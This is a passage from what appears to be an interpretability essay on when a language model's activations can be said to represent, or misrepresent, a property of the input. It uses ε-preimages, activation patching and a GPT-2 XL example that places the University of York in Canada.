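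Patching in a whole activation from another run avoids the problem at the patched site, since some text did produce that vector. But the rest of the run comes from a different text, and perhaps no text would produce the combination. Recorded activations can help, because we can use them to measure how far an altered state is from normal ones.

### What "represents" adds to "encodes"

Neuroscientists faced the same question when they began using brain scans to decode what people were seeing. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), the philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticise the inference that a pattern of neural activity represents whatever information can be decoded from it. A decoder shows what information an experimenter can extract, but the brain may be unable to extract it or may not use it. They recommend looking for a link between the decoded information and behaviour.

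In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposes three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property of its input. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition distinguishes a representation, such as a map, which can itself be wrong, from a mere trace, such as tree rings. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but if a tree grows two rings in one year, the mistake is in our counting them as two years.

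Successful steering doesn't meet these conditions either. Joshi and colleagues point out that a steering vector may mix several concepts, or change the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

#### Preimages and the first two conditions

An ε-preimage provides direct evidence about the first condition. If all its members share a property that other inputs lack, the activation carries information about that property at tolerance ε.

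The ε-preimage can't establish the second condition, because a copy of the information that the model never reads has the same ε-preimage as the copy it does read. Patching supplied the evidence for this condition in the counting and addition models. The addition model's predictable errors also provide the kind of link to behaviour that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein recommend.

#### Can a preimage show an error?

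The third condition is the most difficult. GPT-2 XL tends to place "U of York" in Canada, although the University of York is in England. Suppose the ε-preimage of one of its activations on this prompt contains 40 inputs, of which 38 are about Canadian places and 2, including the prompt, are about English ones. Most of these inputs lack the true feature, being about an English place, so it seems natural to say that the activation misrepresents the university as Canadian.

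The ε-preimage alone doesn't justify saying that an activation misrepresents its input. An input is always at distance zero from itself, so it always belongs to its own ε-preimage. If the activation's content is "the input is one of these 40", that content is true, and content defined this way would be true for any input. To find an error, we have to say that the content is "Canadian" rather than "Canadian, or one of these two English exceptions". Philosophers call the problem of justifying that choice the disjunction problem, and adding more members to the set doesn't solve it.

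If most inputs in an activation's ε-preimage lack the true feature, the reason may also be that the activation contains no information about that feature. If 95 percent of all inputs are about places outside England, an activation that encodes nothing about location will have about 95 percent such inputs in its ε-preimage. The feature consistency rate is low both in this case and in the York case, so a low rate doesn't show whether the activation lacks information about the feature or encodes it wrongly.

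The York example looks more like error because the other members point to a particular wrong answer. If only a tenth of all inputs are about Canada, 38 out of 40 is far more than we'd expect by chance. By contrast, when the addition model gets a carry wrong, its activation at the equals sign mostly lacks the information about the ones digits, so we needn't suppose that it encodes a false carry.

The way the rest of the model uses the activation could justify the simpler content, "Canadian". Suppose later layers normally use activations in this region to produce Canadian answers, and they do the same for "U of York". The activation then has a role that it performs correctly for Canadian places and incorrectly for "U of York", which is roughly what Harding's third condition requires.

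We could test this by recording the activation at the same site for "University of York", which GPT-2 XL places in England, and patching it into the run on "U of York". If the model then answers "England", the difference between the two activations matters for the mistake. We would also need to patch the "U of York" activation into prompts about other English places and see whether the model then places them in Canada. Huang and colleagues did neither experiment, so this is a plausible but unestablished case of misrepresentation.
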